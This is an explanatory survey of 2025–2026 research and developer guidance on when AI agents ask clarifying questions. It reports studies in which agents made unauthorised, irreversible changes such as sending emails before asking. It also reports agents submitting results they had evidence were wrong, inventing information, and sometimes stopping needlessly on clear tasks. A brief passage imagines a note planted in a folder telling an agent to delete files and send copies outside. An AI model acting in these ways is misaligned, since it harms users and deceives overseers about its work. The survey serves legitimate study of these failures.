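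They go further in their abstract and say that deferring any type of clarification past the middle of a run is worse than never asking. Their results don't support this. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of code repair tasks, providing the goal at 90% of the run still raised success from 0.46 to 0.71, and late information about constraints and inputs also helped. The claim fits missing inputs on MCP-Atlas, where success was 0.25 with clarification at 90% and 0.33 with none, but that is a difference of about two cases out of 28. The samples are small throughout. The steep drop for goals between 10% and 30% of the run is based on 18 combinations of task and model, of which 14 succeeded with the earlier message and nine with the later one. On a third benchmark, the agents mostly failed even with full instructions, so timing could hardly matter.

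The agents in this experiment received the information without asking for it, so the experiment doesn't test whether they would notice in time that it was missing. In a separate test with 100 sessions per model, the models could ask for themselves. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked its first 50% of the way through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. These are older models, but if newer ones ask as late, they will often learn the goal when knowing it no longer helps much.

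Li, Wang and colleagues tested timing differently, by letting their two models keep asking the client questions while writing the software. Luna's pass rate fell from 49% of the jobs to 26%, and GLM-5.3 Flash's fell from 39% to 13%. The models also explained the requirements less well at the end. The researchers suggest that the agents confused old assumptions with newer answers. An agent that can always ask later may also start building before it has asked enough.

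Neither experiment supports asking questions before looking at anything. The agents in the Upwork test could read the files before they asked the client a question, and some gaps, like those in HiL-Bench, appear only after work begins. For a long job, the safest order is probably to look through the available material, settle the goal before building anything, and ask smaller questions about inputs as they come up.

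### Questions about the wrong things

Ask2Decide, the benchmark in *From Questions to Decisions*, tests whether agents can tell which missing facts matter. It has 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers or assigning nurses. An operator, who plays the user, knows things about the day that the records don't show. One vehicle might have to be back by 10:00, for example, although the records allow 11:40. Each plan gets a loss of 0 if it is the best possible and 1 if nobody could carry it out, with values in between for plans that work but cost more than necessary. The value of learning a fact is then

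min over plans of max(loss if the fact holds, loss if it does not).

This is the loss of the safest plan an agent could choose without asking. The formula takes the worst case instead of averaging over probabilities as the value-of-information rule does, so the researchers didn't have to decide how likely each fact was. If the same plan is best whatever the answer, the value is zero, even if the answer means less money for the user. In a task about blending candy, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but leaves the best recipe unchanged, while the true price of maltose changes the recipe.

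The value of learning a fact also depends on what else the agent knows. In the driving task, learning about the 10:00 return is worth 0.353 to an agent that has only the records, but 0.007 to one that knows all the other facts. Learning that each passenger's ride is limited to 25 minutes is worth nothing on its own, but 0.141 once the agent knows all the other facts.

The researchers paired many of the useful facts with useless ones that sound just as important, such as another vehicle's return time, which doesn't affect the plan. They then checked which facts four models had learned before submitting a first plan. GPT-6.1 Sol had learned 52% of the useful facts and 41% of the useless ones, Gemini 3.8 Flash 39% and 32%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 43% and 38%. GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost no questions. On the 17 largest tasks with exactly computed values, this small preference for useful facts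 disappeared. GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11 questions per task and learned 37% of the useful facts and 39% of the useless ones.

Between 58% and 98% of the first plans were impossible to carry out, depending on the model, compared with 5% to 28% when the models got every fact in advance. GLM-5.3 Flash did worst, although it was one of the two models that gained a lot from asking in the Upwork test, where its instructions listed the kinds of detail to settle with the client.

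Ask2Decide is harder than most real conversations because its operator answers only questions about specific items, so "Any other constraints?" gets no useful reply. This rule prevents an agent from collecting every fact with one question, but it also excludes the open questions that librarians rely on. A real dispatcher asked one might well mention the 10:00 return. The benchmark therefore probably underestimates what agents could learn from a helpful person, though it shows that they are poor at working out on their own which details could change a plan.

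### Simulated and real users

Most of these results depend on language models playing the user, but real people answer differently. In *From Questions to Decisions*, 19 people played the operator in 79 sessions and wrote 321 replies. When the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of their replies rejected it or gave a hint without stating the fact that would have corrected it. A simulated user with no tuning to human behaviour left the fact out in only 7% of such replies. An agent that relies on the user to explain what is wrong will therefore do better in a simulation than with real people.

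The agent's first plans looked worse with the simulated user than with people, but its revised plans looked slightly better. With the same agent on the same 22 tasks, 33% of first plans were impossible to carry out when people answered, against 48.5% with the simulated user. After revisions, the figures were 7.6% and 6.1%. The participants were not scheduling experts. They worked from notes and had been told to answer only specific questions, which may have made them less forthcoming than a dispatcher would be, although the simulated user had the same rule.

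*ChatBench* (2025), which compares benchmark scores with how well people do when they work with an AI, reports a related problem. Before it was trained on real conversations, the study's simulated user couldn't reproduce human mistakes and greatly overestimated how often people reach the right answer with an AI's help.

Simulated users make mistakes. In the Upwork test, GPT-5.6 Luna played the client, and a second copy of the model checked every reply before the coding agent saw it. The checker sent back 561 of 4,418 replies, and a little over half of those were wrong. Real clients also misremember things and contradict themselves, and nobody checks what they write. Luna's 43-point gain from asking was measured with answers that were nearly always right.

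These simulations don't capture another benefit of asking, because a simulated client has complete requirements from the start, while a real one may not have decided yet. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) describes a study in which programmers used Aporia, an assistant that asked them about design decisions. Nine participants said its questions raised points they had not thought of, and one said they would otherwise have missed at least five of their decisions. Programmers who used Claude Code instead relied mainly on what they already knew to notice decisions they needed to make. How well Aporia helped people put vague intentions into words depended on the quality of its questions. These findings are participants' own reports, so they show that people found the questions useful but don't show that the software was better.

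### Ordinary conversations

The gaps in benchmark tasks exist because someone put them there or chose tasks that had them. To see how often vague requests cause trouble in everyday use, Shao, Zhao and colleagues at Stanford University analysed 249,834 Claude.ai conversations from 25 April to 9 May 2026 in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026). To protect privacy, Anthropic ran the analysis with a tool that uses a language model to label each conversation, and gave the researchers only totals for groups of conversations.

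Friction, defined as anything that slows the user's progress towards a goal, appeared in 49.7% of the conversations. In 42.0% of those, the user's request left something out and the model misread it. That comes to about 21% of all conversations. In a further 9%, a vague request alone caused the friction. Model failures such as made-up facts or missing abilities accounted for most of the rest.

A clarifying question would not necessarily have prevented the trouble in all of that fifth. The data don't show what the assistant could have worked out from the conversation, or whether the user could have answered. The definition of friction also includes "clarification loops", so a conversation in which the assistant asked a sensible question could count as having friction. The researchers also judged much of the friction productive, meaning that it led to clarification, refinement or learning.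 A model assigned the labels, so their accuracy depends on that model. The researchers adjusted its instructions until its labels matched their own on ten sample conversations for each category, a small check for a quarter of a million conversations.

When something went wrong, users most often tried to fix it themselves. In about half of the conversations with friction, they corrected the model or supplied what was missing, and 62% of those conversations ended productively. In a chat, the user may need only one more message to correct a wrong guess. The sample excludes Anthropic's agent products, Claude Code and Claude Cowork, where a model can work for hours from a misreading before the user sees any of the results.

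## What developers tell assistants to do with an unclear request

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents on how their models should behave. The first version of OpenAI's document, the Model Spec, came out in 2024 and listed "Ask clarifying questions when necessary" as one of ten default behaviours. Since then, the company has had to work out when a question is necessary for a model that can delete files and spend money.

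The current edition of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI says in its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, that it updated the document because models now take more consequential actions and need good judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the old in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. By that account, a model facing an ambiguous question should cover all the interpretations if it can. It should also seek clarification as needed or offer a safer alternative, and check with users who might not stand by their request on reflection. With the old reports folder, the agent could draw up a list for each interpretation, or offer to archive everything as the safer alternative.

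Mowshowitz finds the new edition similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, so the October 2025 wording is still a fair guide to what the company wants. In that edition, OpenAI (2025) told the assistant to respond to unclear intent with a robust answer or a safe guess if it could, stating assumptions and asking questions "as appropriate". Agents had a stricter standard when the user's goals were unclear. They were to act cautiously and minimize the expected irreversible harm from a misunderstanding.

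This is close to the value-of-information rule, except that it singles out losses nobody can undo. Archiving the reports by mistake causes almost no such loss, so the agent can go ahead. Deleting them by mistake does, and so does archiving salary lists on a shared drive, because colleagues who have read the figures will still know them after the lists are removed.

In one of OpenAI's examples of a misunderstood task, which closely resembles the folder case, the user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. OpenAI's remedy was for the assistant to identify the actions that depend most on its assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask about those.

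### Few interruptions and no wrong assumptions

In the 2025 edition, OpenAI also wanted the assistant to assume that users have goals like those of an average, reasonable person, and to avoid "unnecessary or trivial clarifying questions". An average person probably doesn't want three hundred work files permanently deleted, so the assistant has reason to archive them without asking. But the user's employer may require staff to destroy reports after five years, and the assistant couldn't learn that from an assumption about average people.

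In one of OpenAI's worked examples, a user asks the assistant to unsubscribe from newsletters they don't read and to delete promotional emails from the last six months. This request is much clearer than "clean up", since it names the action, the kind of email and the period, but OpenAI still classed going straight ahead as a violation. In the response OpenAI approved of, the assistant offers to show the list of newsletters before unsubscribing and to archive the promotional emails instead of deleting them, then asks whether that sounds good.

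The assistant has a reason to ask even though the user's meaning is clear, because it has to decide which of perhaps thousands of messages are promotional and will almost certainly get some wrong. A list of the messages it plans to delete lets the user catch errors that "Are you sure?" would miss. Someone who chose the word "deleting" might still find the question tiresome.

OpenAI also recognised that if an assistant asks for approval of trivial actions, users may get into the habit of approving everything. They would then say yes to the question about deleting the reports without reading it. Leaving out the small questions therefore saves time and also makes users more likely to answer the important ones carefully.

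The company's product announcements put more weight on speed. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* present GPT-5.4 Thinking, from March 2026, as delivering what the user asked for "with less back and forth". The model can show a plan at the start, so that the user can correct it while it works and needs fewer turns afterwards. In this report's terms, the plan is a stated assumption that the user sees early. Because the model doesn't wait for approval, the plan suits a user who is watching the screen but offers little protection against a wrong deletion when the user is away.

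A model can achieve both "less back and forth" and "no costly misunderstandings" if it can tell which questions matter. Ask2Decide showed, using planning tasks, that agents are poor at this. If a developer pushes such a model to ask less, the model may stop asking useful questions as well as useless ones.

### Long tasks and absent users

In September 2025, OpenAI added principles for agents to the Spec, comparing the assistant to a consultant who works under an agreed scope. In the October edition, the scope covers which sub-goals the assistant may pursue, what side effects are acceptable (such as spending money or accessing data), and when the assistant must stop for clarification or approval. A good scope settles the most consequential uncertainties about what the user wants, and it should prevent unnecessary interruptions both while the two sides agree on it and later.

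In OpenAI's example, a user asks the assistant to book everything for a business trip to London on given dates, with a hotel near Canary Wharf. The assistant replies with a list of six items. Some repeat the request, and others fill gaps in it by assuming that the user prefers non-stop flights, proposing a limit of $4,000, and planning to finish within 24 hours. The assistant then asks for corrections and for permission to start.

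This approach combines stated assumptions with a question, and the user has to reply only once. In the earlier case of ten gaps each worth 1.2 to settle, ten separate questions with a burden of 1 each would gain 2 in total. If reading and answering one list of assumptions has a burden of 3, the list gains 9, provided the user spots every wrong assumption in it. For the folder, the agent might write: "I'll move reports last opened before 2024 to the archive, leave the financial ones where they are, and delete nothing. Is that right?"

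The list has to come before the work, though, so it can't cover gaps that appear later, like those in HiL-Bench. Suppose the user has agreed to the plan and gone home, and the agent then finds forty reports with no date. Under the 2025 rules, if the decision about what to do with them falls outside the agreed scope, the agent must notify the user and get approval, even if going ahead seems to be in the user's best interest. If the decision is within the scope and the agent still can't tell what the user would prefer, it should make reasonable assumptions that would be acceptable across the plausible scenarios.

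That last rule is more cautious than maximising the expected result. In the folder example, an agent that maximises the expected result would delete the undated reports if it were 99% confident that the user wanted them deleted. An agent that has to choose something acceptable on every plausible reading would leave them alone, unless it dismissed the remaining 1% as implausible. OpenAI set no figure for how unlikely a reading has to be before the agent can ignore it.

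Every scope also had to include a shutdown timer. When it runs out, the assistant stops until someone confirms a new scope, so an overnight job can't run indefinitely on an old misunderstanding. For irreversible steps, OpenAI recommended backups, trial runs and a record of how to reverse what the agent did. A backup would make deleting the reports reversible, so the agent would have less reason to ask. It wouldn't help in the email example, where the assistant might have to sign up for each newsletter again.

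The agent may also find instructions in the folder. By default, text in files and tool outputs has no authority under the Spec. OpenAI clarified in October 2025 that a model may sometimes treat relevant tool output as having implicit authority, if this fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects. A note to keep financial reports for seven years probably qualifies, since obeying it removes nothing. A note to delete everything and send a copy to an outside address doesn't, and the agent should ask the user about it. Reading the folder is therefore a safer substitute for asking the user what to keep than for asking what to delete.

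### Who can switch the questions off

The Model Spec ranks instructions by authority. Root rules come from OpenAI, and nobody can override them in a conversation. OpenAI's system-level rules rank next, followed by instructions from developers (here, companies that build products on OpenAI's models) and then those from users. An explicit instruction from a user or developer overrides user-level defaults.

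In the October 2026 edition, OpenAI moved the section on controlling side effects from root to user level, so a user can now explicitly waive the preference for cautious, reversible actions. Mowshowitz regrets the change, but reports that Claude Opus, when asked, answered that it made no practical difference given what users could already do. In the folder example, a user who says "Delete them all and don't check with me" gives permission and also settles what "clean up" means. A user who says "Don't bother me with questions" only rules out asking. The agent still doesn't know whether to archive or delete, and now has more reason to choose the action that the user can reverse.

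Developers' instructions take priority over users', so a company could use a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message) to tell the model never to stop for questions. A product's design can have a similar effect. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user switches on a setting that applies code changes automatically, then asks for a fix to a memory leak. The assistant edits the code without asking, and OpenAI approves. The setting removes the need to ask permission, but it wouldn't help the assistant work out what the user meant by a request to "tidy up" the code.

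Products can also make asking easier. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a tool called AskUserQuestion that lets the model ask the user a question in the middle of a job. The tool only helps when someone is there to reply. In an unattended run, the model again has to choose between waiting, taking a reversible step and guessing.

Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* in January 2026. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the rules of the Model Spec. Anthropic describes it as offering heuristics for weighing helpfulness against other values, and distinguishes between itself, the operators who build on its models, and end users. Anthropic may also give Claude supplementary guidelines on specific matters, including tool integrations. Claude should put these ahead of more general forms of helpfulness, but they should never conflict with the constitution.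 How Claude treats an unclear request in a particular product can therefore also depend on the operator's instructions and Anthropic's guidelines.

### Proposals from outside the companies

The passages on side effects concern actions. For advice, Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026) offers draft text for such documents. The draft says that asking clarifying questions first will often be important, but that the model should give a recommendation if the user wants one and the model has enough context. The author spent a couple of days on the problem and calls the conclusions very tentative.

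In one sample conversation, the assistant moves from asking to answering. An executive at an AI company has to divide computing power between teams and is about to go into a meeting where each will lobby for more. The assistant says the decision deserves a better process and asks whether the meeting's format can change. When the executive replies that there is no time, the assistant recommends a meaningful increase for the alignment team and explains which of its own views influenced the recommendation. In another conversation, a product manager wants ideas for a new career. The assistant describes four directions before asking why they want to leave, so the user gets something useful even without replying.

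Forethought doesn't define "enough context". The value-of-information rule suggests that the assistant has enough when no answer it could get would improve its recommendation enough to justify the trouble of asking. Some of the questions in the draft go beyond clarification. For example, "Should you be making this decision alone?" challenges how the user is deciding, even though the request may be clear. The draft reserves such challenges mainly for unusually consequential decisions, because frequent challenges annoy people.

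Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HUMANAGENCYBENCH*, treat asking clarifying questions as one of six ways an assistant can support human agency, which they define as a person's capacity to willfully shape their future by acting. The others include correcting misinformation and leaving important life decisions to the user. To test whether assistants ask, they had GPT-4.1 write 500 questions that each lacked crucial information, and had another model, o3, mark the replies by deducting points from ten. The 20 models tested averaged 12.8%, and twelve scored under 10%. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest score by far, at 66.9%.

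These models are now old, and the scores don't measure how often they asked. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, asked in a large majority of cases but lost points for generic questions. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that a model could guess or offer a range of information, but they count asking as the supportive response, a preference OpenAI doesn't share. A model that covered every reading of a request would have done what OpenAI recommends and could still have scored badly on the benchmark. The researchers acknowledge that experienced users may prefer the most useful single reply, even if it makes assumptions.

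They found that the best model's score fell with almost any addition to the user's message, such as a word limit or a request to act as a helpful assistant, even though neither of these forbids questions. A company could therefore make an assistant ask fewer questions without intending to, by including instructions about length or tone in the system prompt.

### Intentions and behaviour

OpenAI says the Model Spec partly describes its models and partly sets a target for them. The October 2026 edition still includes a warning that the models in its products "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) points out. These documents are good evidence of what a company wants, and a user can hold the company to them, but they are weak evidence of what a model will do with the folder.

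In OpenAI's *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested models on 596 prompts covering 225 clauses of the Spec, with GPT-5 Thinking as the grader. GPT-4o complied on 72% of them, GPT-5 Thinking on 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%. There are fewer than three prompts per clause on average, so a change in how often a model asks would barely affect the overall figure. Guo and Wolfe also warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, since they don't weight the prompts by importance or by how often such cases arise. The public prompts are mostly simple, everyday text exchanges. They don't yet cover agentic settings, which OpenAI tests internally, so a model could score well on them and still delete the wrong files when working as an agent.

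## How often current assistants ask

An assistant's ask rate means little without knowing how many of the tasks needed a question. Asking questions on 10% of requests is far too few if every request has a serious gap, and too many if none does. Researchers therefore test assistants on tasks where they have deliberately left gaps. They also need a way to answer the assistant's questions without revealing anything it didn't ask about.

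### Building the test

HiL-Bench (Trinh et al., April 2026) uses 150 software tasks and 150 database tasks from two established benchmarks. Annotators removed or obscured three to five pieces of information in each task. For example, an agent may open a table and find seven columns that could each hold the "overall" rating.

Each gap had to make a correct result impossible until it was filled, have a single exact answer, and leave too many possibilities to guess. The annotators couldn't leave out how many times a program should retry a connection, for example, because an experienced developer would guess three. A task stayed in the benchmark only if models solved it at most 5% of the time without help and at least one model solved it about 90% of the time with all the missing information. An agent that fails is therefore more likely to have missed a gap than to lack the skill.

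The agent asks its questions through a tool, which uses a language model to compare each question with a list of the planted gaps. If the question targets one of them, the agent gets the answer. Otherwise, the tool returns "irrelevant question". The tool fills at most one gap per question and rejects broad questions. For the old reports folder, it would answer "Archive or delete?" but probably reject "What is the cleanup for?", even though a librarian would prefer the second. This makes the scores easy to reproduce but penalises some good open questions. According to human labels, the tool was correct to accept 97% of the questions it accepted, and it accepted 91% of the questions it should have.

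The benchmark's main score, Ask-F1, combines precision, the share of questions that were relevant, with recall, the share of gaps that the agent resolved:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a task has five gaps, and an agent resolves four of them by asking 50 questions, only four of which are relevant. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / 0.88, or 14.5%. An ordinary average would be 44%, which would make flooding the user with questions look like a reasonable strategy. An agent that resolves the same four gaps with five questions has an Ask-F1 of 80%.

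An agent that asks one good question and misses the other four gaps scores 33%, more than twice the score of the agent that asks 50 questions. A user who stood to lose three hundred files might still prefer the agent that asks 50. Ask-F1 weighs needless questions against missed gaps the same way in every task, whereas under the value-of-information rule the weighting depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

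### Missed gaps

Trinh and colleagues tested four models that were current in spring 2026. A model passed a task if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Gaps resolved | Questions that were relevant | Ask-F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Database tasks** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
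| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| **Software tasks** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

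The pass rates make the models' asking look worse than it was, because a single missed gap fails the task. An agent that finds each of four gaps with probability 0.61 will find all four about 14% of the time. The share of gaps resolved is a fairer measure, but it is still low. Only Gemini and Claude resolved more than half, and only on database tasks.

Trinh and colleagues used another language model to classify how the models failed in more than 3,600 runs. The GPT models tended to form a wrong belief early and act on it. In one case, GPT-5.4 used a column for economic resilience to find places with "stable economic conditions", even though the documentation stated that the column did not exist. GPT-5.3-Codex asked an average of one question per database task, although each task had about four gaps. Gemini averaged 6.6 questions, but many were too broad or poorly aimed.

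Claude Opus 4.6 noticed that something was wrong more often than the other three models, and was the only one to write that a task was infeasible, but it didn't always act on what it noticed. In eight of the 20 database failures where it had pursued the wrong goal or invented information, it submitted a result despite clear evidence that the result was wrong, even though it could have asked.

Trinh and colleagues attribute poor help-seeking to the model rather than the task, since each family's failures looked similar on database and software tasks. Their scores give some reason to doubt this. Claude had the highest Ask-F1 of the four on database tasks and the lowest on software. It asked about as many questions per task in both (4.5 and 4.7), but only a quarter of its software questions were relevant. The researchers suggest that software work relies more on general good practice, so a model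 can fill a gap with a plausible default, while gaps in an unfamiliar database are easier to recognise.

The full leaderboard includes some later models. GPT-5.5 resolved 53% of the gaps across both kinds of task, compared with 25% for GPT-5.4, and its Ask-F1 was 53%, compared with 34%. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 42%, slightly below the 44% of Opus 4.6. OpenAI may have changed many things between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and the scores can't show which of them improved the results.

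### Guesses that count as successes

HiL-Bench was designed so that guessing fails. On a test where guessing can succeed, a model can do well while hardly asking. *EGOUSEBENCH* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that receive video from a camera the user wears, such as smart glasses, and carry out requests on simulated shopping, video and map websites. In 28 of the tasks, the user refers to something in view, and the video shows several things it could be. The agent can ask questions, and the reply to its first question makes clear which one the user means.

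Six models did these tasks while the video was playing, including GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini 3.8 Flash, both from autumn 2026. Terra, Gemini and Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro each asked a clarifying question in one of the 28 tasks, and the other three never asked. When the agents had the whole recording before they started, Terra and Gemini asked twice each and the other four didn't ask.

Terra nevertheless got 23 of the 28 tasks right, because the score depends only on what the agent has put in the cart or saved by the end. Chen and colleagues reviewed all 78 successes of four models to see what information each agent had when it chose the item. In 69 of them, the request still had at least two possible readings that called for different items, and the agent guessed the right one without asking. A user may be happy with an agent that guesses right 23 times out of 28 when it is saving recipe videos,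 but not when it is deleting files.

The rate was much higher in a second set of tasks, which combined ambiguous references with later changes to the scene or the request. Gemini obtained a clarifying reply in 26 of 68 such tasks and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in 9 of 68. These tasks also allowed 30 steps instead of 20, so it isn't clear what made the agents ask more. But someone who saw only the first set would conclude that Gemini almost never asks.

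### What agents ask about

In Li, Cao and colleagues' *PersonaCUABench* (2026), the gaps come from how different people phrase a request. The researchers had a language model rewrite each of 74 web tasks in the words of four invented people, such as a retired person with little technical knowledge or a manager with a deadline. The rewritten request can leave out requirements, describe them loosely or add new ones. The same language model then answers up to five questions from the agent in character. Of the tasks, 38 involve finding information on live websites, and 36 involve taking an action, such as sending an email or booking a stay, on copies of real sites.

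The table gives the share of runs in which each agent asked at least one question.

| | Information, rewritten | Information, original | Action, rewritten | Action, original |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 23.0% | 21.1% | 53.5% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.8% | 7.9% | 49.3% | 27.8% |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 5.3% | 40.3% | 25.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 4.6% | 2.6% | 22.9% | 8.3% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 3.3% | 0.0% | 27.1% | 13.9% |
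| Muse Glimmer 30B | 3.3% | 5.3% | 16.7% | 8.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.0% | 2.6% | 31.2% | 16.7% |
| Grok 4.6 | 1.3% | 0.0% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.4% | 0.0% |

On information tasks, where people left out the most, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 asked in more than 5% of runs. GPT-6 Astra asked in 23.0%, but it also asked about 21.1% (eight of 38) of the original requests, which were complete. It seems to ask more often than other models in general, and hardly more often when something is missing.

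The much higher rates on action tasks partly reflect requests for permission, which are not clarifying questions. Many of the invented people wanted to review a draft before the agent sent anything. Agents asked a question in 78% of those runs, mostly to confirm, compared with 16% of runs where the person wanted the agent to go ahead. Across all nine models, only 24% of the 609 questions concerned a requirement that the user had omitted. Another 53% were about something the user had already stated, and the rest did not concern any requirement.

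Asking did not reliably help either. The researchers ran GPT-6 Astra again and required it to ask at least one question before acting. On the rewritten requests, the average share of the task it completed went from 43.4% to 42.1%, well within the margin of error. On the original action tasks, it fell from 58.3% to 47.2%. Five of those tasks went from pass to fail, and one went from fail to pass.

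The simulated user caused much of the trouble. It added details that were not in the task in 78% of its answers and contradicted the task in 9%. In one task, the agent asked which year the user meant. The simulated user answered 2025 or 2026, but the website had data only for 2024, so every run with that question failed. Asking helped a great deal in the Upwork test, where Li, Wang and colleagues had a checker correct their simulated client's replies. The forced-question result therefore shows that an agent gains nothing by asking someone who makes up the answers. It does not show how much a real person would have helped.

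Failing to ask questions also explains less of the poor results than one might expect. When an agent scored lower on a rewritten request than on the original, the main cause in 59.9% of cases was that it acted on what the person said but still got something wrong. In only 17.1% did it lose points solely on requirements the person never mentioned.

### Acting before asking

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tests whether agents make changes that the user didn't authorise. Its 201 tasks involve email, calendars and support tickets, and 45 of them are ambiguous. In one, the user wants an agent to forward "Alice's Q3 Plan email", but Alice has sent two emails with that subject. Any change to the data before the agent asks counts as a violation.

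Eleven models did each ambiguous task once, for a total of 495 runs. The agent changed something before clarifying in 38.8% of the runs, asked a suitable question in 56.8%, and did neither in the remaining 4.4%. In 27.3% of the runs, the agent made an unauthorised change that someone outside the workspace could see and the user couldn't undo, such as sending an email.

These agents asked far more often than those in the other tests, probably because their instructions told them to ask a short clarifying question instead of guessing. Having all the emails, events and tickets in the prompt probably helped too, since they didn't have to explore to find the ambiguity. Even so, they often missed it when the items were connected. They acted first in 76.1% of ambiguous runs where the target belonged to something larger, such as an email thread or a recurring meeting, but in only 10.6% where it stood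 alone.

The study also measured needless questions on the 156 clear tasks. It counted a run as needlessly cautious if the agent changed nothing, left the task undone and ended with a question. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate of such runs, at 17.3%, and acted too early least often on ambiguous tasks, at 20.0%. Gemini 3 Flash had the lowest rate of needless questions, at 2.6%, but acted too early in 40.0% of ambiguous runs.

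People don't fully agree on which tasks are ambiguous. Three volunteers judged a sample of the instructions. Where there was a clear majority, they thought a question was necessary in 10 of 13 tasks labelled ambiguous and 8 of 48 labelled clear. So some of the violations may be reasonable guesses, and some of the questions counted as needless may be sensible. All eleven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, are also older than those in PersonaCUABench.

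### Claude Code in real use

Tests with planted gaps can't show how often assistants ask questions during people's own work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) used Claude to classify about 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. The software company Cosmic, in a summary of the study, reports that on the most complex tasks Claude Code asked a question in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted it in 7.1%.

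Only some of the stops were for clarifying questions as this report defines them. The most common reason, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Another 13% were to clarify a vague or incomplete request, 12% to ask for missing passwords or access, and 11% to ask for approval. Offering a choice can also clarify what the user wants, so the share of clarifying questions is probably between 13% and 48%.

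Claude asks for clarification more often on complex tasks. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Complex tasks also give an agent more to ask about, so it could ask twice as often even if it missed the same share of gaps in the request as it does on simpler tasks. Nobody knows how many of these requests left out information that mattered.

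Users most often interrupted Claude Code to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). In some of those cases, Claude Code could presumably have got the same information earlier by asking. But the typical turn lasted only about 45 seconds, so a user who was watching could often correct a wrong guess almost immediately.

Anthropic also writes that it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, so at least one developer trains this behavior directly.

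### The software around the model

The studies described so far mostly compare models, but *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also varied the harness. It tested five models in each of four harnesses on 48 tasks, such as setting directory permissions or transcribing audio. Each task had one complete version and six incomplete ones, in which the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. Each model attempted every version three times in each harness, for a total of 20,160 runs.

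On the incomplete versions, agents asked for information or permission in 26.6% of runs in the NullClaw harness and in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs in the other three (Codex, NanoBot and OpenClaw). The same five models ran in all four, so the difference must come from the harness or from how the models respond to it. Request rates varied more between harnesses (standard deviation 7.4 percentage points) than between models (3.9 points). The larger variation between harnesses is largely due to NullClaw, since the other three were within about two points of each other.

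Nobody answered the agents' questions in this experiment, so an agent that stopped to ask usually left its task unfinished. To estimate how much answers would have helped, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run that included a request with the average result the same model and harness achieved on the complete version of the task. This moved NullClaw from 2.3 points behind Codex to 6.4 points ahead. A benchmark where nobody answers questions can therefore make the harness that asks most look worse than it would be with a real user.

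Results also depended heavily on which information was missing. When the instructions omitted the goal, agents finished only 13.8% of runs, compared with 77.0% when the instructions were complete. When the instructions omitted the constraints, agents finished 77.5% of runs and respected the constraints in only 4.7%, but never did both in the same run.

The estimated gains from answers suggest why. For missing goals, answers would have raised the success rate by 24.1 points, which is possible only if agents asked in at least 24% of those runs. For missing constraints, the gain was 3.2 points. Since about three quarters of the complete tasks succeeded, agents probably asked in about 4% of the runs with missing constraints. An agent without a goal can't get far, so it has a reason to stop, but one that hasn't been told which files are off limits can finish the job without difficulty.

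The 4.7% figure is harsh, because the agents had to obey rules that nobody had given them. In one scheduling task, the researchers deleted the request's ban on reading protected information and still failed agents that read it. A new employee might well have made the same mistake. But agents also did poorly when the constraints were only ambiguous, which gave them something to ask about. They respected the constraints in 46.6% of those runs, compared with 98.7% when the constraints were clear.

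Instructions can also change how often assistants ask. In a follow-up experiment for *Task Success Is Not Enough*, three models received an added instruction to stop and ask before contacting anyone outside the workspace or changing anything the user hadn't named. Their unauthorised changes fell by 52% to 71%. Their task completion rates also fell, by 13 to 17 percentage points, presumably in part because they now stopped to ask about actions the user had already authorised.

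In all these studies, agents often went ahead when the test required a question, and this was still true of models released in the autumn. The results support the view that assistants ask too little, at least about missing information that doesn't stop the work. Averaging the rates or reading them as a trend over 2026 would make little sense, because the studies differ in their tasks, instructions and definitions of a question.

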